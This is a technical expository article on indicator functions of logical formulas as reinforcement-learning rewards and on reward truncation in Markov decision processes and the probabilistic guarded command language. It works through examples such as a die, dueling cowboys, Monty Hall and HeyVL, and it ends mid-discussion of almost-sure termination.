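# Logical formulas as reinforcement-learning rewards: indicator functions and the truncation of a reward to a specification

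## Background: decision processes, rewards and formulas

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone must first define that reward, and one way is to use the indicator of a logical formula, such as "x is odd" or "the robot is at the target". The indicator is the function that equals 1 in the states where the formula holds and 0 in all others. Multiplying an existing reward by the indicator truncates it to the formula, which leaves the reward unchanged where the formula holds and sets it to 0 elsewhere. The exact definitions of both operations come from the theory of programs that make random choices.

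Reinforcement learning researchers turned to formulas because hand-written rewards are hard to get right. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that must carry boxes from one place to another without collisions. The designer must decide when to reward the robot, how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a good move, and how fine-grained the feedback should be. Each decision affects what the robot ends up doing. They attribute this difficulty to using one set of numbers both to specify the task and to guide the learning. A formula only specifies the task, and whether an agent can learn quickly from it is a separate question. The robot's formula is "eventually g and always not o", where g holds at the target and o at an obstacle, and the designer doesn't have to choose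 any magnitudes.

### Decision processes and expected reward

The usual model of an agent in an uncertain environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Pardo, Johnsen and colleagues (2022), in *A Specification Logic for Programs in the Probabilistic Guarded Command Language*, define an MDP by a countable set of states, a countable set of actions, and a function that maps a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. The function may be undefined for some pairs, meaning the action is not available in that state. A state with no available actions is final, and the process stops there. A path is a sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it and the last state is final.

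A policy π determines the actions. Pardo and colleagues use positional policies, where the action depends only on the current state. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, also allow policies where the action depends on all the states visited so far. Once a policy is fixed, only chance determines the path, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

A reward function r assigns numbers to outcomes. In reinforcement learning it commonly pays at every step, and the agent adds up the payments along the run. Pardo and colleagues keep to a simpler case: r takes values between 0 and 1 and is zero everywhere except in final states. A path then earns whatever its last state is worth. The expected reward from a start state σ under the policy π is the average of these earnings, weighted by probability:

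E_σ,π(r) = Σ Pr(path) · r(final state of the path),

where the sum runs over all paths that start in σ and follow π. Pardo and colleagues assume that every policy reaches a final state with probability 1. Without that assumption the path probabilities could add up to less than 1, and one would have to decide what a run that never stops is worth. Gretz (2015), in *Semantics and Loop Invariant Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs*, sets its worth at 0, since a program that fails to finish has behaved in an undesired way.

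A fair six-sided die is about the smallest example in which all this does some work. It has one start state, six final states (x = 1 to x = 6) and a single action that leads to each final state with probability 1/6. Let the base reward, meaning the reward that exists before any formula comes in, be r(x) = x/6. A six earns 1 and a one earns 1/6. There are six paths, so the expected reward is

1/6 · (1/6 + 2/6 + 3/6 + 4/6 + 5/6 + 6/6) = 21/36,

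or about 0.58.

The die leaves nothing for a policy to decide. Where there are several policies, a single figure for "the" expected reward depends on which policy counts, and here two fields part ways. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, usually without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. Program verification starts from a known program and asks what it can guarantee, so it takes the greatest lower bound over all policies:

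E_σ(r) = inf_π E_σ,π(r).

Both fields use the same processes and rewards. But most of the theorems about truncation concern the infimum, and a theorem about the infimum does not automatically hold for the maximum.

### When a state satisfies a formula

In the logic, a state is a valuation, meaning an assignment of values to variables. The notation ε ⊨ φ means that the valuation ε satisfies the formula φ. Pardo and colleagues define satisfaction starting from the simplest formulas. An atomic formula, such as odd(x) or x ≥ 4, holds if it is true for the values that ε assigns to its variables. The formula φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ("and") holds if both parts hold, and ¬φ ("not") holds exactly when φ does not. The formula ∀l·φ ("for all") holds if φ holds for every value of l. The formula φ₁ ∨ φ₂ ("or") abbreviates ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂), and "if … then" is defined from "not" and "and" in a similar way.

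On the die, the outcomes 1, 3 and 5 satisfy odd(x), and 2, 3 and 5 satisfy prime(x). Only 3 and 5 satisfy odd(x) ∧ prime(x), while 1, 2, 3 and 5 satisfy odd(x) ∨ prime(x). We can write prime(x) as "x is not 1, and for all l from 2 to 5, if l divides x then l equals x". The outcome 4 fails this condition at l = 2. Here x is a program variable, and l is a logical variable, which no program can read or change.

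An outcome either satisfies a formula or violates it, regardless of how close it comes. The outcomes 3 and 1 both violate x ≥ 4, although 3 misses it by one and 1 misses it by three.

The logic of Pardo and colleagues has another kind of formula, which contains a program and puts a lower bound on the probability that the program ends in a state satisfying φ. The formula's definition uses the indicator of φ as a reward. Understanding this definition requires knowing how a program can be an MDP.

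### Programs with two kinds of choice

The probabilistic guarded command language, or pGCL, is a small programming language for theoretical work. It has the usual assignments, sequences, conditionals and loops, a skip command that does nothing, and two ways of choosing between subprograms. The probabilistic choice s₁ p⊕ s₂ runs s₁ with probability p and s₂ with probability 1 − p. The demonic choice s₁ ⊓ s₂ runs one of the two without specified probabilities, and the analysis assumes the selection that gives the lowest expected reward.

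McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, explain the difference with a board game. Cards lie face down on numbered squares, sometimes several to a square. The player picks one card blind, turns it over, and rolls a die to select one of the squares listed on the card. The game ends on a square without cards, and the player keeps whatever money is there. The die roll is a probabilistic choice, with odds printed on the card. The blind pick is a demonic choice because nobody knows the odds, so the player can count only on what the worst card offers. In MDP terms, the squares are states, the cards are actions and the money is the reward.

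A program can be read as an MDP whose states are pairs ⟨ε, s⟩, where ε gives the current values of the variables and s is the part of the program that remains to run. An assignment leads with probability 1 to a state with the updated value and skip as the remaining program. A probabilistic choice leads to ⟨ε, s₁⟩ with probability p and to ⟨ε, s₂⟩ with probability 1 − p. At a demonic choice, the policy selects the branch. The final states are those of the form ⟨ε, skip⟩.

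The fair die of Pardo and colleagues is the program

x := 1 ⅙⊕ (x := 2 ⅕⊕ (x := 3 ¼⊕ (x := 4 ⅓⊕ (x := 5 ½⊕ x := 6)))).

From any starting value of x, this yields seventeen states, of which five have a choice pending, six have an assignment pending, and six are final. The six outcomes are equally likely even though the probabilities at each choice differ. For example, to end with x = 3 the program must skip 1 and 2 and then take 3, which has probability 5/6 · 4/5 · 1/4 = 1/6. The sum over paths gives 21/36, as before.

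Now suppose the program is "roll the die ⊓ x := 2". A policy that rolls has an expected reward of 21/36, and one that sets x to 2 always gets 12/36. The guaranteed expected reward is the smaller value, 12/36, but a learner that controlled the choice would roll, for an expected reward of 21/36. If a fair coin made the choice, the expected reward would be the average, 33/72.

An example from Gretz also has loops. Two cowboys, A and B, take turns shooting until one hits. A hits with probability a at each attempt and B with probability b, and a demonic choice determines who shoots first. The reward is 1 in the final state where A has won and 0 everywhere else. There are infinitely many paths, since both may miss any number of times. If A starts, the sum over paths is the geometric series a + (1−a)(1−b)a + …, which equals a/(a+b−ab). If B starts, A's chance is multiplied by 1 − b, because B must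 miss first. The guaranteed value is therefore a(1−b)/(a+b−ab). With a = b = 1/2, the two values are 2/3 and 1/3, so the guaranteed value is 1/3.

### Where the two definitions come from

Ordinary program logic works with conditions that are true or false before and after a program runs. In the early 1980s Dexter Kozen replaced these conditions with real-valued functions of the state. A statement about a program then means that, over many runs from the same initial state, the average final value of one function is at least the initial value of another. The older logic is a special case, with false as 0 and true as 1. Panangaden (2015), in *Probabilistic Languages*, tabulates the correspondence, in which truth values become probabilities, predicates become random variables and states become distributions.

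Kozen's programs had probabilistic choice in place of demonic choice. McIver and Morgan thought this a serious loss, because demonic choice allows a program to serve as a specification. Their example is a nearly fair coin, described as a demonic choice between a coin that shows heads with probability 0.49 and one that shows heads with probability 0.51. No physical coin is exactly fair, but any coin within that range meets the description. Their language pGCL keeps both kinds of choice. The backward method of calculation is Kozen's, and the demonic extension came later (*A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, 2017).

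The method works backwards from the reward at the end of the program. For a probabilistic choice, it takes the weighted sum of the two branches' values, and for a demonic choice, it takes their state-by-state minimum. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (2026) still uses these rules. On the die with r(x) = x/6, the innermost choice, between 5 and 6, has value 1/2 · 5/6 + 1/2 · 6/6 = 11/12. The choice around it has value 1/3 · 4/6 + 2/3 · 11/12 = 5/6. The next two have values 3/4 and 2/3, and the outermost has value 1/6 · 1/6 + 5/6 · 2/3 = 21/36.

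This agreement with the sum over paths is not specific to the die. Gretz, Katoen and McIver (2014), in *Operational versus weakest pre-expectation semantics for the probabilistic guarded command language*, read every pGCL program as an MDP with rewards and proved that the backward calculation yields the expected reward of reaching a final state. With demonic choice, this is the minimum over policies. The formalisation documented in aurora-dtu's *probabilistic Guarded Command Language (pGCL)* includes a theorem to the same effect. The result also clarifies McIver and Morgan's confusing use of "expectation" for any non-negative function of the state, even before any averaging. Gretz remarks that "reward function" would be the better name.

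Pardo and colleagues wanted a logic in which, as in classical logic, a state either satisfies a formula or does not, so they needed a model in which to interpret the formulas. They adopted an MDP interpretation similar to that of Gretz and colleagues, with rewards in final states. They define the indicator [φ], then define the truncation r↓φ as the product r·[φ]. In *Towards a Proof System for Probabilistic Dynamic Logic*, Johnsen, Kamburjan and colleagues (2024) keep this MDP interpretation, use the indicator in the same way, and begin to build an automated proof system on them.

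The indicator and the product both predate 2022. The indicator comes from McIver and Morgan, who write it with square brackets. The product appears, without a name, in the backward rule for conditionals, where the value of "if G then s₁ else s₂" is [G] times the value of s₁ plus [¬G] times the value of s₂. Each term of this sum is a truncated reward. Pardo and colleagues gave truncation its own symbol and applied it to reward functions in general.

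## The indicator of a formula

In symbols, the indicator of a formula φ is

[φ](σ) = 1 if σ satisfies φ, and 0 otherwise.

Once truth values are numbers, we can add them, multiply them and average them over the runs of a program.

Kenneth Iverson introduced the bracket in the early 1960s, before it was used in program logic. It appeared in the book that led to the programming language APL, where he used it for simple relations such as x > 0. Knuth, in *Two Notes on Notation*, extended it to arbitrary statements and argued for its general use. He also found that Guglielmo Libri had written 0 to the power 0ˣ in the 1830s for a similar purpose, to express the function that is 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Textbooks now define the bracket in a single line. *An Introduction to Algebraic Combinatorics* (2025), for example, defines the bracket of a statement as its truth value, so that [2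 + 2 = 4] = 1 and [2 + 2 = 5] = 0.

### The algebra on single states

For a fixed state σ, let a = [φ](σ) and b = [ψ](σ). Both are 0 or 1, and each logical operation becomes an arithmetic expression.

"Not" is 1 − a, which swaps 0 and 1. "And" is the product ab or, equivalently, the minimum of a and b, since each is 1 only if both a and b are 1. The product and minimum agree here only because a and b are always 0 or 1. If both were 1/2, the product would be 1/4 and the minimum 1/2.

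"Or" needs no new idea, since φ ∨ ψ abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ). Substituting the rules for "not" and "and" gives

[φ ∨ ψ] = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab,

which is also the maximum of a and b. Moving the product to the other side gives [φ] + [ψ] = [φ ∨ ψ] + [φ ∧ ψ]. Knuth had earlier treated the corresponding rule for sums over two overlapping sets as a separate axiom, and with the bracket he could derive it.

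The indicator of a "for all" formula is the infimum of the indicators obtained by substituting each possible value v for the logical variable l. This infimum is 1 if the formula under the quantifier holds for every v, and 0 if it fails for any v. For example, prime(x) has indicator 0 at x = 4 because the formula under its quantifier fails at l = 2. The indicator of a "there exists" formula is the supremum instead.

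A formula φ implies ψ in every state exactly when [φ] ≤ [ψ] in every state, because the inequality fails only where [φ] is 1 and [ψ] is 0, which means that the state satisfies φ and violates ψ. Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, uses the same comparison as entailment for all real-valued functions of the state, including those with values between 0 and 1.

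The die shows most of this at once. The last row is for later.

| Outcome x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [odd(x)] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| [prime(x)] | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| [odd(x) ∧ prime(x)] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| [odd(x) ∨ prime(x)] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| [odd(x)] + [prime(x)] − 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

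### The expected value is a probability

Suppose the reward is [φ] and the policy π is fixed. The expected reward is a sum over paths, where each path that ends in a state satisfying φ contributes its probability and each path that ends in a state violating φ contributes 0. The sum is therefore the satisfaction probability of φ under π. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jansen, Kaminski et al., 2015) states this for programs without demonic choice. With demonic choice, the infimum over policies gives the guaranteed probability.

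Cock wants probabilities here because of a problem in computer security. An attacker who guesses a secret at random has some chance of being right from every initial state, so if a logic only distinguishes secure states from insecure ones, every state counts as insecure. The expected value of the indicator gives the probability that the secret stays hidden.

*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) uses an indicator as the objective in a robot example. The robot must travel from position 0 to position g. A slow step moves it by 1 and then breaks it with probability 0.05, while a fast step moves it by 2 and then breaks it with probability 0.3. It stops when it breaks or arrives. With [p ≥ g] as the reward, where p is the final position, the highest expected value is 0.95 to the power g − 2, or about 0.86 for g = 5. The best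 policy takes slow steps until two units remain and then takes one fast step.

That last step looks reckless, but it is optimal because the formula doesn't require the robot to arrive in working order. The robot moves before it may break, so a robot that breaks on arrival still satisfies p ≥ g. If it must also arrive unbroken, the reward is the product [p ≥ g] · [not broken]. The policy with the fast finish then succeeds with probability 0.86 · 0.7, or about 0.60. The best policy is now to go slowly all the way, which succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

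### Where the algebra stops

For a fixed policy, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The rules for indicators that use only sums and constants therefore hold for probabilities too. The probability of ¬φ is 1 minus the probability of φ, and the probabilities of φ ∨ ψ and φ ∧ ψ add up to those of φ and ψ. On the die, 2/3 + 1/3 = 1/2 + 1/2. (Even sums become unsafe with demonic choice. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* gives the program "x := true ⊓ x := false", which guarantees neither value with any positive probability, although it is certain to produce one of them.)

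The product and minimum rules for "and" generally do not carry over from indicators to probabilities. Pardo and colleagues show this with the odd and prime outcomes of a die. Each formula has probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4 and the minimum is 1/2, but the conjunction holds only at 3 and 5 and has probability 1/3.

The probability of a conjunction equals the minimum of the two formulas' probabilities only if one formula implies the other, apart from outcomes of probability 0. It equals their product only if the formulas are independent. Two formulas of probability 1/2 on a fair die are never independent, because their conjunction would need probability 1/4, which is one and a half faces.

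This went wrong because the two averages measure how much probability each formula has, but not which outcomes carry it. The conjunction of "odd" with "x is 2, 4 or 6" has probability 0; with "x is 1, 2 or 4" it has 1/6; with "prime" it has 1/3; and with "odd" itself it has 1/2. Each of these formulas has probability 1/2 on its own, so no function of the two separate probabilities can give all four answers. At most, they can bound the probability of the conjunction.

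Pardo and colleagues prove the following one. If a program ends in a state satisfying φ with probability at least p₁, and in a state satisfying ψ with probability at least p₂, then it ends in a state satisfying both with probability at least

max(p₁ + p₂ − 1, 0).

The proof starts from the inequality [φ] + [ψ] − 1 ≤ [φ ∧ ψ], which holds in every state. If both formulas hold, both sides are 1. If exactly one holds, both sides are 0. If neither holds, the left side is −1 and the right side is 0. Taking expected values under any policy gives the bound for that policy, so the bound also holds for the worst policy.

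The same case distinction shows how much the rule gives away. The left side falls short of the right by exactly 1 wherever both formulas fail, and nowhere else. So, when p₁ and p₂ are the exact probabilities under one policy,

p₁ + p₂ − 1 = Pr(both hold) − Pr(neither holds).

On the die, both formulas hold at 3 and 5, and neither holds at 4 and 6. The rule therefore subtracts 1/3 from 1/3 and returns 0. This result is true of any formula after any program, so it gives no information. The bottom row of the table shows the calculation for each face.

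No better lower bound follows from p₁ and p₂ alone, because for any two values some case meets it exactly. If the total probability is spread evenly along a line of length 1, with φ holding on the first p₁ of it and ψ on the last p₂, they overlap as little as possible. For example, if φ holds at 1 to 4 on the die and ψ at 2 to 6, their probabilities are 4/6 and 5/6, and they share the faces 2, 3 and 4, which have probability 4/6 + 5/6 − 1 = 3/6. The largest possible overlap is min(p₁, p₂). Both limits go back to George Boole, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in the 1930s.

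The rule is therefore useful mainly when the probabilities are high. The bound for the conjunction is p₁ if ψ is certain, and 0 if both individual bounds are below 1/2. It also weakens quickly as requirements accumulate. Ten requirements that each hold with probability 0.95 jointly hold with probability at least 0.5, but for ten at 0.9 the bound is 0. Multiplying the indicators before averaging avoids this problem. The expected value of [odd(x)] · [prime(x)] is exactly 1/3, but computing it requires the program itself, not just the two separate results.

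Another error can arise when each probability is maximised separately. Verscht and colleagues give a small program in which the policy chooses whether to set (x, y) to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The highest probability of x = 1 is 1, and so is the highest probability of y = 1, but different policies achieve them. Applying the rule to these two maxima would give the conjunction a probability of 1, although its probability is 0 under every policy. The rule applies only if both numbers describe the same policy or are guarantees that hold under every policy.

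Disjunctions are easier to bound. Pardo and colleagues' rule gives only the lower bound min(p₁, p₂) because it requires just one of the two bounds to be true, without specifying which. If both are true, the disjunction has probability at least max(p₁, p₂), because it holds wherever either formula does. This is again the best possible bound from the two numbers, since one formula may imply the other. In the die example, both versions give 1/2, while the true value is 2/3. A lower bound of 0.1 for φ is also a lower bound for φ ∨ ψ, so the bound remains informative when the probabilities are low.

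"For all" has the same difficulty as "and". Toss a fair coin, let x be the result, and let l range over heads and tails. For each l, the probability that x = l is 1/2, but the probability that x = l for all l is 0, since x can't be both. So the infimum of the expected values is 1/2, while the expected value of the infimum is 0. Pardo and colleagues prove that a bound for the "for all" formula carries over to each of its instances, and use this example to show that the converse fails. For "there exists", the inequality reverses, because some value of l equals x with probability 1, but each individual value equals x with probability only 1/2.

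### Other numbers for true and false

Logic does not require true to be 1 and false to be 0. If we assign true and false two different finite numbers, t and f, and φ is true with probability p, the expected value is f + (t − f)p. We can always recover p from this expected value, but only t = 1 and f = 0 make it equal to p for all p.

*Diophantine Approximation of Anergodic Birkhoff Sums over Rotations* (2023) defines, next to the usual bracket, a variant that is 1 for true and −1 for false. Negating a formula changes the sign of its value. But the product of two values is 1 whenever the formulas agree, even if both are false, so multiplication no longer represents "and". Multiplying a reward by this variant flips the reward's sign where the formula is false, whereas the ordinary indicator would make the reward 0. If the formula is true with probability p, the variant's expected value is 2p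 − 1, which is 0 for a fair coin.

The more important alternative replaces 1 with infinity. *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2023) introduces HeyVL, an intermediate language for encoding many different verification problems about probabilistic programs. Its assertions take values from 0 to ∞ because they must express not only probabilities but also quantities with no upper limit, such as expected running times. In HeyVL, ?(φ) is ∞ where φ holds and 0 where it fails.

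Using infinity for "true" makes sense when "and" means minimum. Combining a quantity with "true" should leave the quantity unchanged, and under the minimum only the largest value on the scale does that. For a running time of 40, min(40, ?(φ)) is 40 where φ holds and 0 elsewhere, while min(40, [φ]) is at most 1, so the running time is lost. More generally, min(r, ?(φ)) equals the truncated reward r · [φ] for any non-negative r. Pardo and colleagues do not need infinity because their rewards stay between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest value and min(r, [φ]) gives the same result.

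Because its quantities have a largest value, ∞, HeyVL can also define an implication between them. For quantities X and Y, X → Y is ∞ in states where X ≤ Y, and Y in the others. Schröer and colleagues prove that X ≤ Y holds in every state exactly when X → Y is ∞ in every state. A comparison of two functions, such as checking whether a proposed lower bound is correct, can therefore be done by checking one formula, which suits automation. HeyVL's assume statement uses this implication, and its assert statement uses the minimum.

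This indicator works less well under multiplication, though, and its expected value no longer gives the probability of φ. Schröer and colleagues follow the usual measure-theory convention that 0 · ∞ = 0. (Knuth similarly wanted the ordinary bracket to have a "very strong 0", which makes a product 0 even if the other factor is undefined, such as 1/0.) If φ has probability p, the expected value of ?(φ) is p · ∞, which is 0 if p = 0 and ∞ otherwise. For a die roll, the expected value is therefore ∞ both for rolling a six and for rolling an odd number, although an odd number is more likely.

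To specify a probability in HeyVL, one caps the embedding ?(φ) at 1, which gives the ordinary indicator min(1, ?(φ)). Schröer and colleagues do this for Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol, in which competing processes toss coins to decide which gets access to a shared resource. The reward is min(1, ?(ok)), where ok records whether exactly one process was selected. The lower bound on its expected value is min(2/3, ?(i > 1)), where i is the number of competitors. This bound is 2/3 when there are at least two competitors and 0 otherwise.

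Schröer, Haase and Katoen (2025), in *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing*, use both embeddings in one program. A network sends a packet with equal probability along a reliable route or one that drops it with probability 0.0005. The reward at the end is [delivered], with expected value 1/2 + 1/2 · 0.9995 = 0.99975, above the required 0.99. For the branch between the routes, HeyVL takes the minimum of the two branches' values, with ?(·) around the branch conditions. The implication gives the branch not taken the value ∞, so the minimum is the value of the branch taken.

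## What the expected value of an indicator reward measures

If a run collects the indicator [φ] once, in its final state, the expected value of [φ] is the probability that φ is satisfied. If the run instead receives a reward of 1 at every step where φ holds, the expected value measures something other than this probability. The value also depends on who resolves the choices that the model leaves open and, if some runs never end, on what reward those runs receive.

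### When the reward arrives

*Highly Incremental* (Schröer and Katoen, 2026) adds a statement "reward *a*" to a version of pGCL without demonic choice. Each time a run executes the statement, it adds *a* to the run's total reward. The expected total depends on where the statement appears in the program.

The expected value of "reward [φ]" placed at the end of the program is the probability that φ holds in the final state. If "if φ then reward 1" is placed after every statement instead, the expected total reward is the expected number of visits to φ, which can be larger than 1. This number also depends on how finely the model divides time. Inserting a skip, which does nothing, at a point that every run passes with φ true raises the expected number of visits by 1 but doesn't change the probability that φ holds at the end.

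Schröer and Katoen reward only the first visit to a state satisfying φ by using a ghost variable, which records information about the run without influencing it. The variable, "seen", starts at 0, and after every statement the program runs "if φ then (reward [seen = 0]; seen := 1)". Later visits add nothing, so the expected total reward is the probability that the run ever reaches such a state.

*Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2024) gets the same probability by changing the MDP. It puts a reward of 1 on every state that satisfies φ and redirects all transitions out of those states to a sink with reward 0, so each run collects the reward at most once. The redirection also cuts off whatever the agent was supposed to do after satisfying φ, whereas the ghost variable leaves the rest of the run intact.

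Discounting makes early arrival worth more by multiplying a reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. Schröer and Katoen use a counter τ that starts at 0 and replace "reward a" with "reward γ^τ · a; τ := τ + 1". This counter advances only at reward statements. The first-visit construction executes no reward statement before the first visit, so τ would still be 0 on arrival and the visit would earn the full 1 however late it came. Discounting by time requires a counter that advances at every step.

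Suppose a run lasts ten steps and we compare two policies. Policy A is certain to visit φ exactly once, at step 5. Policy B enters φ at step 1 with probability 0.5 and then stays there through step 10; otherwise it never reaches φ. With γ = 0.8, the expected rewards are:

| Reward | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if φ holds in the final state | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 at the first visit | 1 | 0.5 |
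| 1 at every visit | 1 | 5 |
| 1 at the first visit, discounted | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 1 at every visit, discounted | 0.33 | 1.79 |

If φ means "the robot is at the target" and the robot only has to drop off a box, A is the better policy, since it never fails. Only the undiscounted first-visit reward ranks A first. If the robot has to stand guard at the target, the visit count is closer to what we want, and it ranks B first.

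With γ = 0.8, the discounted first-visit values are 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 for A and 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.40 for B, so B scores higher even though it fails half the time. The values are equal when γ⁴ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.84, and with γ = 0.9, A leads by 0.59 to 0.45. If the run breaks off with probability 1 − γ before every step, the discounted first-visit value can be read as the probability of reaching φ before the run breaks off, which is a more demanding event than the one the formula describes.

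In any run that ends, the indicator of "φ holds at the end" is at most the indicator of "φ holds at some point", which is at most the number of visits. The expected values are in the same order under every policy. The first two agree if φ can never become false once it is true, and the last two agree if no run can visit φ twice. All three agree if every run stops as soon as it reaches φ, so a designer doesn't have to choose between them in that case, though discounting still makes a difference.

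Another construction by Schröer and Katoen relates the visit count to the first visit. It gives the expected value of f(total reward) for any increasing function f. They replace "reward a" with "reward f(τ + a) − f(τ); τ := τ + a", where τ now holds the total so far, and add a reward of f(0) at the start. The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards sum to f of the final total. If the total is the visit count and f(x) = [x ≥ N], the expected value is the probability of at least N visits. For N = 1, the reward for each visit is [τ + 1 ≥ 1] − [τ ≥ 1] = [τ = 0], which is the first-visit reward again.

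The expected number of visits is the sum of these probabilities over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For policy A the sum has a single nonzero term, 1, and for policy B it has ten terms of 0.5, which add up to 5. A learner with a visit-count reward can therefore raise its score by staying longer when it visits, without becoming more likely to visit.

### Who resolves the choices

When the model has several policies, each of these quantities has a lowest and a highest expected value. In an example from Verscht and colleagues, a robot chooses between slow steps and risky fast ones. With the same program and indicator, it reaches position 5 with probability 0.86 under the best policy and 0.49 under the worst. Under the worst policy, the robot takes only fast steps and must survive two of them, each with probability 0.7, before the last step brings it to the goal.

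Verscht and colleagues treat the choices as decisions that a planner has yet to make, so they take the maximum, as a learner would. Pardo and colleagues take the infimum because a demonic choice in a program may stand for a scheduler, an opponent or a detail that a programmer will settle later.

For an indicator in the final state, each value determines the other. If every run ends, the probability of φ under a given policy is 1 minus the probability of ¬φ, so

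highest probability of φ = 1 − guaranteed probability of ¬φ.

The robot thus fails to meet its goal with probability at least 0.14, whatever actions it chooses. A method that computes only guaranteed probabilities can still find the best value a learner could reach, by computing the guaranteed probability of ¬φ and subtracting it from 1.

Of the two values, only the minimal expected reward is always attained by some policy. Batz and colleagues prove that a single policy attains it and that this policy needs no memory of earlier states. Pardo and colleagues can therefore consider only positional policies, because an opponent with memory could not lower the probability any further.

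When there are infinitely many states, an optimal policy may not exist. In an example by Batz and colleagues, the agent can stop at any stage n and collect n, or wait for the next stage. It can collect an arbitrarily large amount, but no policy collects an infinite amount, and waiting forever earns 0. The same thing can happen with an indicator. Suppose that stopping at stage n satisfies φ with probability n/(n + 1). The supremum is 1, but no policy attains it, because every policy that stops could have done better by waiting one stage longer.

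### A formula for a guaranteed probability

Pardo and colleagues build the guaranteed probability into their logic with the formula [s]_b φ, meaning "after program s, φ holds with probability at least b". A valuation ε satisfies it exactly when

b(ε) ≤ E_ε([φ]),

where the right-hand side is the guaranteed expected reward when s starts from ε. The bound b is a function because the guarantee may depend on where the program starts, as it does for Rabin's mutual exclusion protocol.

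The formula is about a probability, but it is either true or false in any given state, so it can appear inside other formulas, even after another program. Suppose we roll the die and then play a game that we win with probability x/6. After a roll of 4, 5 or 6, the chance of winning is at least 2/3, so [game]_2/3 win holds. The formula [roll]_1/2 [game]_2/3 win is therefore true. The inner formula doesn't distinguish a 4 from a 6, because it is true after either roll. The nested formula alone therefore implies only that we win with probability at least 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3, while the actual probability is 21/36.

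The negated formula ¬[s]_b φ means only that the guaranteed probability of φ is below b; it is not a statement about ¬φ. An upper bound on the probability of φ requires a second guarantee, [s]_c ¬φ. Pardo and colleagues prove that if [s]_b φ and [s]_c ¬φ both hold, the probability of φ under every policy lies between b and 1 − c. They call this Joni's Theorem, after Joni Mitchell's song "Both Sides Now".

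The choice of event for the lower bound therefore matters. One of their examples estimates the bias of a coin from repeated tosses. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the estimate is off by more than 0.2 with probability about 0.04. Their formula requires an error above 0.2 to have probability at least 0.04, which a much worse estimator would also satisfy. They can still judge the estimator because the program has no demonic choice and they compute the probability exactly. To guarantee quality, the formula should instead require an error of at most 0.2 to have probability at least 0.95.

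#### The demonic coin

The program "x := H ⊓ x := T" is a coin that lands in whichever way suits an opponent. Three formulas describe it:

- [coin]_1 (x = H ∨ x = T)
- [coin]_0 (x = H)
- [coin]_0 (x = T)

In each case no larger bound is possible. The worst policy for heads always picks tails, and the worst policy for tails always picks heads. The two zeros don't have to add up to 1 because they come from different policies. Joni's Theorem also gives no information here, since it only places the probability of heads between 0 and 1.

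Without demonic choice this can't happen. Pardo and colleagues prove that if a purely probabilistic program satisfies φ ∨ ψ with probability at least b, there are bounds for φ and for ψ that add up to at least b. For a fair coin, which lands heads or tails with probability 1, the bounds are 1/2 and 1/2. They also check that a probabilistic choice between x := 0 and x := 1, whatever its bias, satisfies x ≥ δ with at least the probability that the demonic choice guarantees, for any number δ. The reverse fails because a fair coin flip between the assignments gives x ≥ 1 with probability 1/2, while the demonic choice guarantees only probability 0.

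#### Monty Hall

In the Monty Hall game, a host hides a prize behind one of three doors and the player picks a door. The host then opens an empty door that the player did not pick, and the player may switch to the remaining one. Pardo and colleagues write the hiding place as a demonic choice and the player's first pick as a random choice with probability 1/3 for each door. If the first pick is right, the host has two empty doors to choose from, and that choice is demonic too. The formula to prove is

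switch = true → [game]_b (choice = prize),

and the question is how large b can be.

For any fixed hiding place, the player's first pick is right with probability 1/3, and switching then loses whichever door the host opens. If the first pick is wrong, which has probability 2/3, the host can open only one door, and switching leads to the prize. The player therefore wins with probability 2/3 for each of the three hiding places, so the minimum over hiding places is also 2/3.

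Pardo and colleagues sum this up as a probability of "at most 2/3", but the formula gives a lower bound. Both bounds hold here because switching also loses with guaranteed probability 1/3, so by Joni's Theorem the probability of winning is exactly 2/3, whatever the host does. A player who never switches wins only if her first pick was right, which has probability 1/3. The prototype prover of Johnsen and colleagues proves the bound of 2/3 for a player who always switches, and the same proof attempt fails for one who never does.

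The guarantee depends on the order of the choices. The policy selects the hiding place before the player picks, so the hiding place cannot depend on her pick. If we swap the first two lines of the program, the host hides the prize after seeing which door she picked. Against a player who switches, the worst policy puts the prize behind that door, and her guaranteed probability of winning drops to 0. The same happens in the original order if she always picks door 1 instead of picking at random. The average over a uniformly random hiding place would be 2/3 in all these versions, so only the infimum distinguishes them.

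### Runs that never end

Pardo and colleagues assume that every policy reaches a final state with probability 1. This assumption, called almost-sure termination, allows infinite runs as long as they have probability 0. Schröer and Katoen give the example of a web server that repeats a database call until it succeeds, with probability 1/2 at each attempt. The server could in principle fail forever, but the probability of n failures in a row shrinks to 0 as n grows, and on average it needs two calls.

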